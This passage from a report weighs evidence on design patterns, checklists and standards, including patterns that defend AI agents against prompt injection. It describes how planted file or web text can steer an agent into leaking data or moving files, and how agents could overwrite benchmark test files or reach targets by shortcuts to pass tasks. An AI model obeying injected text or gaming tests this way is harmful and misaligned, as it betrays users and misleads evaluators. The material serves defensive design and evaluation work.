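| Create a channel with compression and encryption | Decorator | 6.4 | 3.0 | < 0.001 |
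| Add a plotter to a graphics library | Abstract Factory | 37.5 | 32.0 | 0.10 |

A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. With this many comparisons, p-values just under 0.05 are weak evidence.

Observer, in which displays sign up to receive new data, more than doubled the time for programmers who had not yet taken the course. After the course, most of the extra time disappeared. Decorator was the clearest success. When programmers added error correction, 13 of the 15 with the simpler version made mistakes, because they had to change several places in the right order, while nobody with the Decorator version did. But when they set up a channel with two extras, six of the 14 who used Decorator got it wrong and nobody with the simpler version did. The pattern had moved the ordering problem from the person who extends the code to the person who uses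 it.

Prechelt and colleagues advised programmers to use the pattern when in doubt, because unexpected requirements often turn up. The advice is sensible, but it rests more on experience than on the experiment, which deliberately excluded unexpected requirements. The programs were also tiny, at 279 to 682 lines, and the programmers wrote their answers on paper without running them.

Later attempts to repeat the study gave inconsistent results. FORRT's *A controlled experiment in maintenance*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts from 2011, two with mixed outcomes and one that failed. The team at Brigham Young University concluded that the question "remains wide open".

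A larger replication explained some of the disagreement. *A Multi-Site Joint Replication of a Design Patterns Experiment* (Wilson, 2016) describes how Krein, Prechelt and colleagues ran the Decorator and Abstract Factory tasks at four universities in three countries and combined the results with earlier ones, for a total of 126 participants from five universities and 12 companies. Decorator was better than the simpler design as long as the programmer had some prior knowledge of it. Abstract Factory, which puts the creation of related objects in one place, mostly made no difference, and programmers needed more knowledge or experience to benefit from it.

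If a pattern helps mainly people who already know it, publishing a catalogue is not enough, and somebody has to teach the pattern. A catalogue also becomes less useful as it grows, because fewer programmers know all of it.

### Security patterns in the classroom

None of those tasks measured security. *Does organizing security patterns focus architectural choices?* (2012) tested whether adding annotations to the pattern descriptions, as several researchers had proposed, made it easier to choose a pattern. Yskout and colleagues had 90 master's students strengthen a software design with security patterns. Students with annotations had fewer alternatives to consider but took just as long to choose.

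Three years later, Yskout and colleagues tested the central claim in *Do security patterns really help designers?* (2015). Thirty-two teams of master's students designed a banking system of realistic size, some with security patterns and some without. The researchers detected no difference in the security of the designs or the productivity of the teams. The teams still preferred to have the patterns, much as the students with the air-traffic catalogue rated it more useful but didn't produce better work.

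The study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. If half of the 32 teams had patterns, a standard statistical test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if it was at least about one standard deviation, which is large. The result does rule out the more enthusiastic claims that a catalogue lets a designer with little security knowledge produce a much safer system.

*How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* (2024) reports an experiment with 24 master's students in Hamburg. Critics often object to such experiments because students are not professionals. The researchers gave the usual reply, that they wanted to study novice developers and that the students, who had 1.1 years of work experience on average, were reasonable stand-ins. This reply works well for security patterns, because advocates say these patterns help designers without much security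 expertise.

Experiments with students on small programs are less useful for judging what patterns do for experienced teams. Krein and colleagues' result suggests that a pattern may be least useful to students who are meeting it for the first time in a course. Students also work on a design for weeks at most, so they never have to change it years later, and no real attacker tries to break it. Much of the point of a pattern is to let somebody change one part of a system without reading the rest, which matters less in a 400-line program that a programmer can read from start to finish. Patterns could therefore help more in a big system, but they could also cause more confusion there when nobody recognises them.

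Safety engineers have even less evidence to rely on. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, surveyed patterns for aircraft, cars, railways, medical devices and power plants. Typical design patterns add a redundant component or bring the system to a safe state when something fails. The survey also covers argument patterns, which are reusable structures for the arguments in safety cases. They found few validations and concluded that nobody knows whether these supposed best practices are best, or even proven, though the examples support the design patterns better than they support the argument patterns.

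"Proven" has a strict meaning in this field. Under IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems, an element is proven in use only if somebody has shown that dangerous design faults are unlikely enough for every safety function that relies on it. Three known uses would not be nearly enough evidence. A sound pattern can also create a new weakness. Gleirscher and Kugele cite work on attackers who deliberately trigger a safety mechanism in a car to force the system into its safe state.

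### Do AI catalogues record practice or propose it?

AI catalogues differ greatly in how far they follow the Gang of Four's rule of including nothing new.

*An AI Pattern Language*, an early collection by Elish and Hwang at the New York research institute Data & Society, comes closest to a record of practice. Elish and Hwang interviewed people who were building AI products and grouped their answers under challenges such as protecting privacy. For example, the founder of a facial-recognition company described estimating a shopper's age and sex on the camera's own device and discarding the image at once. This became the pattern "Establish a Catch and Release Data Pattern". The same challenge includes "Ignore the Anxiety Around Privacy: It's a Red Herring", which came from interviewees who thought the concern held back innovation. A designer can't follow both patterns, and Elish and Hwang did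 not intend the collection as a set of recommendations. It is more useful as a picture of how the industry thought than as guidance.

Lu and colleagues built CSIRO's catalogue from documents they found by searching five academic databases and the first ten pages of Google results. They left out papers that dealt only with principles or only with algorithms. When several sources described the same solution, they recorded it as a pattern. For instance, a few papers described protecting privacy by training a model across many devices without collecting the data in one place, so they added this to the catalogue as "federated learner".

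They sorted the patterns into three groups. Governance patterns are for regulators, managers and team leaders, process patterns are for the steps of development, and product patterns are for the design of the system itself. One governance pattern is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a product on a small scale under relaxed rules. According to the entry, applying may be expensive, and a product that works in the sandbox may not work at scale. Its examples include a sandbox in the EU's AI Act, which was still a proposal when they collected the material. An example like this shows that officials supported the idea but doesn't show that it worked.

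Several catalogues of patterns for AI agents appeared in 2026, and they lean further towards proposals. In *Agentic Design Patterns*, Dao, Lam and colleagues (2026) divided an agent into five subsystems and derived 12 patterns from that division and from the literature. They describe the framework as primarily conceptual and have not yet measured whether it makes agents more reliable. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (2026) has 46 patterns and demonstrates them on one case, a system for matching patients to clinical trials. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* has 12 patterns, of which eight adapt established software techniques, such as limiting how often a program may call a service, and four are new. Its case study examined 129,040 lines of an open-source agent framework and found security and cost controls scattered through the code. This is evidence that the problem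 exists, but not that using the patterns would solve it.

When people arrive at a pattern separately, that is a better sign that it describes something real. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) points to four independent papers between April and July 2026 that implemented the same idea, scanning the output of an agent's tools before the model reads it. This doesn't show that the defence is strong, because people can just as easily converge on a weak one.

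There is little evidence that people use these patterns. CSIRO presents the catalogue by Lu and colleagues as a deck of instructional cards for everyone working in AI, but doesn't say how many people use it. Plan-then-execute has been better received, at least among people who write about agents. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to implementing it, calls it a cornerstone of robust agent systems. A count of working products that follow the pattern would be stronger evidence of adoption.

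The Gang of Four's patterns have been adopted more fully. Programmers still use the names in conversation, and language designers have built some of the patterns into their languages. A modern Java programmer who loops over a list uses the Iterator pattern without thinking about it. Peter Norvig argued in 1996 that 16 of the 23 patterns became simpler or unnecessary in more flexible languages. As with memory safety, building written advice into people's tools may be the surest way to get them to follow it.

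### Six patterns against prompt injection

The patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published in 2025 are also partly proposals, and several build on earlier prototypes or on ideas from the programmer Simon Willison. Unusually, they share one principle, which is that once an agent has read untrusted text, its design must make it impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action. This includes what the agent writes, since a link in its answer could carry private data to an attacker.

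They expect general-purpose agents to remain unreliable as long as both the agents and their defences depend on current kinds of language model. Each pattern therefore gives up some generality:

| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Reacting to results, or handling requests nobody foresaw | In a user's request, select the wrong action from the list |
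| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its actions before it reads outside data | Changing course because of what it finds | Alter the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, which another step combines | Tasks that don't split into separate documents | Falsify the answer about its own document |
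| Dual LLM | One model plans and holds the tools, while another without tools reads untrusted text; ordinary software passes the results between them unread | Planning around what the text says | Corrupt a result that later goes into an email |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program in advance, and the program handles the data | Anything the program didn't anticipate | Alter data that passes through the program |
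| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Replies that take account of the user's wording | Influence the first step, such as a database search |

Most of the patterns don't fully satisfy the principle on their own. For example, a forged email to a colleague is harmful even if the plan included sending an email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend combining patterns, and work through ten applications to show how. These are design exercises and don't measure how many attacks got through or how many tasks the agent could still finish.

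One of the ten is an assistant that organises files on a computer. A user might ask it to find all tax-related PDFs and move them to one folder. The attacker controls the contents or name of at least one file and wants to steal data or run commands.

The first design gives the model full use of the command line. It could do almost any task, but one malicious file could take over the computer, and the model might delete files by accident. The second design asks the user to approve each command. Most users couldn't tell whether a command was safe, and an attacker could disguise a harmful one. The third uses the action-selector pattern with a list of ready-made commands. The model never reads the files, so text in them can't affect it, but it also can't judge whether a document is about tax.

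Plan-then-execute is a poor compromise here, though it looks like a good one. The plan restricts which tools the agent uses, but the tools it allows are dangerous enough by themselves. For example, the model might commit to only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Planted text could then persuade it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

In the last design, a controlling model has a separate model check each file and accepts only a yes or no answer. Ordinary code then moves the files marked "yes". A malicious file can get itself moved to the tax folder, but it can't affect any other file. This design limits the user to tasks that break down into a simple question about each file.

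The comparison revealed a weakness of plan-then-execute in this application that a catalogue entry alone would not have. This is a good reason for pattern authors to publish worked cases along with their entries.

### Restricting agents and detecting attacks

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* contains a pattern of each kind. Besides the Prompt Guard filter, it has "Tool Scope Sandbox", which checks every tool call against lists of permitted folders, commands and websites. The sandbox can block access to an unlisted folder without having to detect an attack, as the filter must.

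That difference affects how long each pattern stays useful. A restriction can hold however an attack is worded, but attackers can reword their text until a filter misses it, and each new model may respond to wordings that the previous one ignored. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites a study in which attacks adapted to their targets got past twelve recent defences. A high score on a benchmark of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop new ones.

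Dongol proved a version of this claim and checked the proof by computer. The proof defines security by comparing the real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. A definition that never let an outsider's message affect what the agent reveals would be too strict for a useful agent to meet, because an assistant that answers meeting requests is supposed to reveal when its user is free.

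Suppose *s* and *s′* are two possible values of the user's private data. Let L(agent) be the set of all pairs (*s*, *s′*) that an attacker can tell apart by sending the real agent some text and watching what it does, and let L(reference) be the same set for the imaginary agent. The real agent is secure if

L(agent) ⊆ L(reference).

An agent passes if an injection gets the attacker nothing that an ordinary message could not. It still passes if planted text makes it reveal the user's calendar, because it would have done the same for a genuine meeting request, but it fails if the text makes it send a password-reset code.

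The main theorem is about a fence, a rule in ordinary software that takes tools away from the agent. If, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the fence permanently removes every tool an injection could call, then every plan is secure in this sense. Before that moment, the model has read nothing hostile. Afterwards, an injection may lead the model to attempt a tool call, but the software blocks it, so the attacker sees only what the imaginary agent would have shown. The proof does not depend on how well the model resists manipulation.

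The position of the fence is critical. Suppose an agent reads an email and then looks up a secret. If the fence comes after both steps, an injected instruction can send the secret out first. If it comes between them, the instruction can still send out any private data the agent already held in memory. To prevent both leaks, the fence must be in place by the time the agent reads the email. A short pattern entry that advised designers to "withdraw tools after untrusted input" could easily lead them to place the fence too late, much as the equations for the laser's electrodes misled people about which details mattered.

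The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, that the secret does not affect when the model obeys the injection, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their exact timing. It covers leaks, not other damage such as deleted files. It also doesn't apply to agents that choose each action as they go, because they have no fixed plan to compare against. The fence alone is not enough in the dual-LLM pattern, where an injection corrupts an answer instead of causing a call. Designers have to check the assumptions again when they add a new tool or a permanent memory, but mostly not when they only swap in a newer model.

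Restrictive patterns are more likely to fall out of use because they are inconvenient than because attackers defeat them. An agent that loses its email tool on reading a message can't reply to that message, and a fence that blocked every action would pass Dongol's test but leave the agent unable to do anything. The conflict between safety and usefulness is sharpest for coding agents, whose value comes largely from reading documentation and other people's code. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues could offer, the agent would see outside code only as a rigid description of its functions, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters and no explanations or examples. A company selling a coding agent has a commercial reason to let it read everything and add a filter instead.

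## When do checklists work?

Checklists are for people who already know how to do a task but might leave out a step, whereas design patterns help people work out how to build a system. Checklists take the least effort to write of these formats, and researchers have measured their effects on hundreds of thousands of patients.

In some hospitals, deaths and infections fell sharply after staff began using a checklist, while in others there was no measurable change. Experiments with programmers have found small benefits or none. Checklists seem to help most when people know the right steps but skip them, and when someone present can insist that a skipped step be done.

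### The bomber with locked controls

On 30 October 1935 the Boeing Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, took off from Wright Field in Ohio, climbed to about 300 feet, stalled and crashed. Two of the five men on board died. The investigating board, whose findings are reproduced in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash*, attributed the crash to a lock on the elevator and rudder. It could not tell whether the crew had forgotten to release the lock, had released it only partly, or had released it but the mechanism was faulty. In an account published in the Air Force Historical Foundation's *30 Oct 1935*, the co-pilot recalled that neither he nor the pilot had unlocked the controls. The new lock was inside the aircraft, while earlier aircraft had used a piece of wood with a red streamer, which was hard to overlook.

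Air Corps staff then wrote checklists for takeoff, flight, before landing and after landing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013) describes several forerunners, including a British squadron's 1918 notes on the Bristol Fighter, but pilots had to learn those by heart. The magazine credits the checklist with saving thousands of lives. That is plausible, but aircraft and training improved over the same decades, and there is no comparable group of airlines that flew without checklists.

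Pilots use a checklist in two ways. With a read-and-do list, one pilot reads out an item and the other carries it out before they move on. With a do-and-confirm list, the crew sets up the aircraft from memory, and then one pilot reads out the items while both check the settings. In *Human factors of flight-deck checklists*, a study for NASA, Degani and Wiener (1991) explained that a do-and-confirm list protects the crew twice, because it backs up their memory and the pilots back up each other. A read-and-do list provides no backup, so a crew that loses its place after an interruption can miss an item without noticing.

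Few crews have faced enough emergencies to remember every step. *Cockpit Checklist Fundementals* (2023), a briefing from the aviation-safety firm PRISM, quotes the US regulator's guidance that most operators use do-and-confirm for normal flight, but that inspectors should not accept it for emergencies without substantial evidence that it works. The usual emergency method is to call out each item, do it and then verify it.

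Degani and Wiener also watched 42 crews at work, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (1991). Some pilots recited the list from memory with the card still in its slot. Others gave the correct answer without looking at the switch, or called out several items at once. Length was part of the problem. One airline's list had 81 items between engine start and takeoff, for an aircraft used on short routes, where pilots may run the checklists up to ten times a day. Two airlines flying the same Boeing model had 50 and 13 items for the same phase of flight. Managers tended to add an item after each incident, which showed that they had responded but made pilots take the whole list less seriously.

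A checklist also needs something to remind people to start it. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit took off without extending the flaps, and 156 people died. The crew had not completed the taxi checklist. Northwest pilots usually did so within a minute or two of starting to move, but this crew was interrupted several times, and by then the aircraft had passed the part of the airport that normally reminded them to do it.

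### Surgery and catheters

The surgical checklist combines reminders with conversation. Before the first cut, for example, everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the surgeon describes the steps that might go wrong. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. The researchers recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients, introduced the checklist, and then did the same for another 3,955. Complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%.

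Besides the checklist, each hospital had a local leader, support from its managers, a full-time data collector and a visit from the main researchers, who had also told the hospital where its existing practice was weak. The hospitals had plenty to improve. Before the checklist, only 34.2% of patients received all six of the safety steps that the researchers measured, and afterwards 56.7% did.

The best-known disappointing result for checklists comes from Ontario, which began requiring hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists in July 2010. Many hospitals adopted one shortly before. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before adoption and the three months after. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%,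 but neither change was statistically significant. The results are consistent with a reduction of up to 20% in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving of deaths that Haynes and colleagues saw.

A similar pair of studies concerns central venous catheters, tubes that doctors insert into a large vein and that can let bacteria into the blood. Pronovost and colleagues (2006) gave 103 intensive-care units, mostly in Michigan, a checklist of steps such as washing hands, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine and avoiding the groin. Within 18 months, the mean infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use. EAGLE's *Checklist principles*, training material for bowel surgeons, treats this study as proof of principle for checklists. But the units also put the supplies on one cart, asked every day whether each catheter could come out, and received regular reports of their infection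 rates. Nurses had permission to stop a doctor who skipped a step.

England then ran a programme called Matching Michigan in about 200 intensive-care units, which joined in stages. Bion and colleagues (2013) reported that infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days. However, infections had been falling just as fast before the staff were trained, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't show that the programme worked. Units that joined later also started from lower rates. Infections that patients had acquired before reaching intensive care fell too, and the programme could hardly have caused that.

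| Study | Where | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 8 hospitals in 8 countries | 11.0% complications, 1.5% deaths | 7.0%, 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101 hospitals in Ontario | 3.86% complications, 0.71% deaths | 3.82%, 0.65% |
| Pronovost and colleagues | 103 intensive-care units, mostly in Michigan | 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days | 1.4 |
| Bion and colleagues | About 200 intensive-care units in England | 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (first adult units to join) | 1.48 (all adult units) |

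### Why the hospital results disagree

Defenders of the surgical checklist usually argue that Ontario's hospitals did not really use it. But almost all the large community hospitals reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, thought complete compliance unlikely. A nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is washing, and the form looks the same as one the team completed together. Hospitals that had to publish their compliance also had a good reason to want full forms.

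Audits elsewhere have found much lower use. At a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, staff did not fill in the checklist for 38% of emergency operations and paused before the first cut in only 67% of them, according to *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*.

This defence is reasonable but hard to disprove, because supporters can say of any failed checklist that people used it badly. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals used a special programme or training to introduce the checklist, rather than just handing out a form. If a checklist works only with local leaders, training and feedback, the studies that show large benefits are tests of that whole package. A ministry that can require the form but not the rest should expect a result closer to Ontario's.

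Another explanation is that some of the improvement would have happened anyway. None of the four studies randomly assigned hospitals or units to a group without the programme, so each relies on comparing the same places at different times. Hospitals often join a safety programme when they are already trying to improve. In the study by Haynes and colleagues, the people recording complications also knew whether the checklist was in use, which could have influenced what they recorded. Comparing the same places over time can also hide a benefit, as it could have in Ontario if something else was making outcomes worse.

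Two randomised trials reduce this doubt. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the surgical checklist in two Norwegian hospitals, one specialty at a time in random order, to compare operations with and without it over the same period. The complication rate was 19.9% without the checklist and 11.5% with it, but the overall difference in deaths was not significant. Marsteller and colleagues (2012) randomly chose which of 45 American intensive-care units would start the catheter programme first. The infection rate in those units fell to 1.33 per 1,000 catheter-days, compared with 2.16 in the units still waiting. Both trials combined a checklist with training and local support, so neither shows what the checklist would do alone.

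Reviews of the wider literature reach cautious conclusions. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* covers 25 studies of the surgical checklist and found inconsistent improvement in adverse events after surgery. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* covers 13 studies, all before-and-after comparisons or other observational studies. *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* looked at hospital checklists more broadly and found limited evidence that they work.

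Together, the hospital studies make it likely that a checklist can save lives as part of a serious effort to change how a team works. They give little reason to think that requiring a checklist is enough by itself.

### Checklists for reviewing code

Programmers routinely read each other's changes before accepting them, which gives them an obvious moment to use a checklist. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 developers to review 160 lines of Java with two planted vulnerabilities. One wrote users' unencrypted passwords to an error log. The other protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm that specialists have long considered broken. The researchers randomly divided the developers into four groups:

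| What the developers received | Developers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 | 7 |
| An instruction to look for security problems | 41 | 19 | 25 |
| The instruction and a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 | 20 |
| The instruction and a 7-item checklist tailored to this code | 41 | 19 | 28 |

Developers who were told nothing about security found 12% of the planted flaws, and those who received only the instruction found 54%. Those given the longer checklist found 51%, and those given the tailored one found 57%. Neither checklist made a statistically significant difference compared with the instruction alone, though the groups could easily have been too small to detect a modest one.

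The developers' comments suggest why. Many who missed MD5 didn't know it was weak, and one considered it and judged it a good choice. A list can remind someone to check the algorithm, but they still need to know which algorithms are safe. Most items on the surgical list don't have this problem. For example, a nurse can confirm that the sponge count is complete without making a difficult judgment.

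The experiment probably also put checklists at a disadvantage, because it involved a single review and the instruction had just told people what to look for. In ordinary work, reviewers don't get a fresh instruction before every change. A checklist might keep their attention on security for longer, or they might start ticking it without reading, as some pilots did. Finding out which happens would take months of observation.

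Pavlína Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues compared a simple checklist, a guided one that led reviewers through the code step by step, and no checklist. Each of the 70 developers, most with little reviewing experience, did three reviews. The guided checklist helped with a small change, and the simple one helped with one of the two large changes. These results are weak because performance was low in every group. Wurzel Gonçalves, quoted in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, explains that step-by-step guidance gets in the way of a reviewer's own approach to complicated code. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research, concludes that checklists can help with complex reviews but may make simple ones worse.

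### Fairness checklists and the NeurIPS form

In AI, Madaio and colleagues (2020) designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Most had seen fairness work depend on a few motivated individuals, who sometimes risked their careers by raising problems. The practitioners hoped a checklist would give these people a formal reason to speak up, but worried that colleagues would treat a complicated question as a form to complete. Many items therefore ask a team to discuss a question, such as who might be harmed, instead of answering yes or no. Madaio and colleagues studied what practitioners wanted from a checklist and did not test whether it made systems fairer.

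NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has asked authors to complete a checklist with each paper since 2021. The checklist covers limitations, statistical uncertainty, access to code and possible harms. Authors may answer "no", and the conference tells reviewers not to reject a paper just for that.

Most of the evidence on checklists for paper authors concerns what authors report. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and Pineau and colleagues (2021) found that about three-quarters of accepted papers that year came with code, up from about half the year before. But the conference also introduced a policy encouraging code sharing at the same time, so the checklist may not explain the whole increase. Only about a third of reviewers said the checklist answers were useful. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) studied 10,405 responses to a similar checklist at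 language-processing conferences. Papers reported more of the requested details after the checklist was introduced, and papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. The link with acceptance may simply mean that careful researchers write better papers, but it also gives authors a motive to answer "yes" whenever they can.

At NeurIPS 2024, Goldberg and colleagues offered authors a language model that compared their checklist answers with their papers. Authors volunteered 234 papers, and over 70% of survey respondents found the tool useful. However, invented justifications could raise the model's scores. An automated check can help an honest author who has forgotten something, but it does much less to stop box-ticking.

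### A checklist that found broken benchmarks

The clearest success in AI is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote for people who build or use tests of AI agents. They present it in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. One part covers whether an agent needs the ability in question to pass a task, another covers whether the scoring recognises success correctly, and a third covers how developers report the results and their limits.

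They applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their scoring, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. Some of the errors were large:

- τ-bench includes impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and counts a task as passed if the agent leaves the booking system unchanged. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, which beat an agent based on GPT-4o.
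- SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the files without the password. It could therefore score 100% without solving any task.
- KernelBench varied the numbers it fed to a program but not their arrangement in memory, and overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.
- OSWorld relied on live websites that had since changed. This broke 13 of 46 tasks in one section, and one agent's score there came out 28 points too low.

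For safety work, a score that is too low can be worse than one that is too high, because a company may decide that a model is not capable enough to need safeguards.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which measures whether agents can break into websites. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers secrets from the delay. CVE-Bench counted an attack as successful if the word "SLEEP" appeared in the database's log, even if the database never paused. This inflated results by 32.5 percentage points. They found another error while working on an item about showing that each task can be solved. Agents kept passing one type of attack in trial runs, which looked suspicious, and Zhu and colleagues discovered that the agents could reach the target server by a shortcut. Checklist items are more likely to catch mistakes when they require someone to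 run the system than when they are only questions about whether it works.

Experts using the checklist found serious errors in published benchmarks, but these results don't show how much the checklist contributed. The same people wrote and applied it, they drew partly on problems already known in some of these benchmarks, and nobody searched for the errors without it. In the experiment with air-traffic professionals, a catalogue helped people with security knowledge but could not be shown to replace that knowledge. The checklist may have the same limit, since some items, such as whether the answers are complex enough to prevent guessing, need expert judgement. A fair test would give the same unfamiliar benchmark to two groups of developers and the checklist to only one of them.

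### Which AI safety tasks suit a checklist?

A checklist is most likely to help with a task that people repeat, because they get careless with familiar steps and can improve the list as they learn. They must also know the steps in advance. The work needs a natural pause, such as the moment before a surgeon's first cut, and someone present must have the right to stop the work if an item has been missed. In Michigan, the nurse's right to interrupt the doctor may have mattered as much as the list.

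Several AI safety tasks meet some of these conditions:

| Task | Are the steps known? | Is there a natural pause? | Who could stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting an evaluation of an agent | Mostly: clear old files, hide the answers, fix the software versions | Before the run | The researcher in charge |
| Giving an agent a new tool | Mostly: limit its permissions, test it with hostile text, arrange a way to switch it off | Before the tool goes live | The system's owner |
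| Releasing a model | Partly: staff can confirm that tests took place, but interpreting them takes judgement | The launch review | A reviewer with power to delay the launch |
| Supervising an agent as it works | Partly | Only if developers build one in | The user, or software that blocks the action |
| Looking for unknown kinds of failure | No | Not at any fixed point | Nobody needs to |

Checklists work best at the start of an evaluation. Teams run evaluations often, a mistake can spoil the results without anyone noticing, and a ten-minute delay does little harm. Launch reviews also have an obvious pause for a checklist, but stopping a launch can cost a company a great deal of money. If the reviewer reports to the manager whose deadline is at risk, the form may be filled in completely but have little effect, as in Ontario. Checklists are poorly suited to searching for new failures because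 the most valuable finding is one nobody thought to list. A short list can still ensure that testers cover the known attacks before exploring.

Incidents need a separate kind of list. If an agent starts copying data to an unknown server, the engineer on duty may never have handled such an incident, so a read-and-do list makes more sense than one for confirming steps done from memory. In aviation, Burian's *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* used pilot interviews and simulator observations to show that emergency lists are often written for conditions that differ from those in real emergencies. An AI company would need to rehearse its list with the people who will use it, preferably outside normal working hours.

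Software can take over many of the simplest items. Evaluation software could block a run while the agent can read the answers, so nobody would have to remember to check. Boeing took this approach with the 757 and omitted items from the normal checklist if the aircraft's alerting system would announce them. Some airlines kept those items on their lists anyway, because alerting systems can fail. In the Detroit crash, the alarm that should have warned the crew about the flaps never sounded.

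## What do engineering standards add?

An outside body owns the text of an engineering standard, so a company can't rewrite it when a requirement becomes inconvenient, as it can with its own checklist. Auditors can check the company against the standard, customers can write it into contracts, and legislators can refer to it in law.

The best evidence that standards change conduct comes from workplace safety, where one large study linked certification to a 20% fall in injuries and illnesses. But in the American chemical industry, companies that joined a voluntary code with no outside checks cut their pollution no faster than other companies. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI yet. Safety engineers rely heavily on numerical limits on dangerous failures, which are hard to apply to a model that learned its behaviour from data.

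### How a committee writes a standard

ISO and IEC, both in Geneva, publish most of the international standards that matter here. IEC covers electrical and electronic technology and ISO covers nearly everything else. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country, such as BSI in the United Kingdom. A joint subcommittee called SC 42 has handled AI since 2017. A new standard usually takes about three years:

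1. A national body or a committee proposes it. Work starts if enough of the participating countries vote in favour and several promise to send experts.
2. A working group of these experts writes a draft. Their employers usually pay for their time and travel.
3. The countries on the committee send comments, and the group revises the draft until it reaches consensus. ISO defines this as the absence of sustained opposition on important points, so it doesn't require unanimity.
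4. All the national bodies can vote on the result. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. If the draft then needs technical changes, the countries vote again. ISO or IEC publishes and sells the standard, and ISO reviews its standards every five years.

Within each country, a national committee of company staff, academics, officials and others decides how to vote.

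The committee also has to choose what kind of requirement to write. For the travel agent that reads hotel pages, a design requirement might say that the agent's email tool must be disabled before it opens an outside page. An inspector could check that quickly, but the clause might also forbid safer designs invented later. A performance requirement might allow no more than one leak per thousand hostile pages. Engineers could meet that target however they liked, but the laboratory would need test pages that resemble future attacks. A management requirement would only oblige the company to assess and manage the danger, but it would still apply however the technology changed.

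### Legal effect under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act states its requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, in general terms. For instance, a system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure. The EU relies on harmonised standards to supply the detail.

The European Commission first asks CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, to write a standard. Their joint AI committee drafts it, and the national standards bodies vote on it. If the Commission finds that the text matches the law, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, under Article 40, a system that follows the standard is presumed to comply. Regulators can still challenge the system, but they have to show that it does not comply. Article 40 also applies to general-purpose models.

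Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a company with a biometric system, such as facial recognition, may assess the system itself only if it has fully applied them. Otherwise it must pay an outside assessor.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create this presumption. That standard covers risks to and from an organisation as it pursues its own objectives, and a company could manage those well while neglecting the harms to people's health, safety and fundamental rights that the AI Act covers. The European committee is therefore writing separate standards, and is behind schedule.

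Legal presumptions make the committee's membership more important. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 members it had identified on the European AI committee came from companies or consultancies. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for three years, which few charities or university departments can afford.

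Defenders of the system reply that these engineers know how the products work, and that a standard written without them would be unusable. They add that countries vote, not companies. EU law also requires the standards bodies to encourage participation by consumer groups, trade unions, environmental groups and small firms, and the Commission helps pay for it. The argument about expertise is strong, because much technical knowledge is never written down. The voting rules are less reassuring, because a multinational can have staff on several national committees, and experts have settled most of the text before anyone votes. Consumer groups and unions can comment at the European level but have no vote there.

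### Failure rates in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system responding correctly when something goes wrong. Individual industries have adapted it, as carmakers did in ISO 26262.

Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank rises to a dangerous level about once every five years. A shutdown system, made up of a sensor, a controller and a valve, has to release it. The company decides that it can tolerate one burst tank in 10,000 years. If *p* is the probability that the shutdown system fails when needed, then

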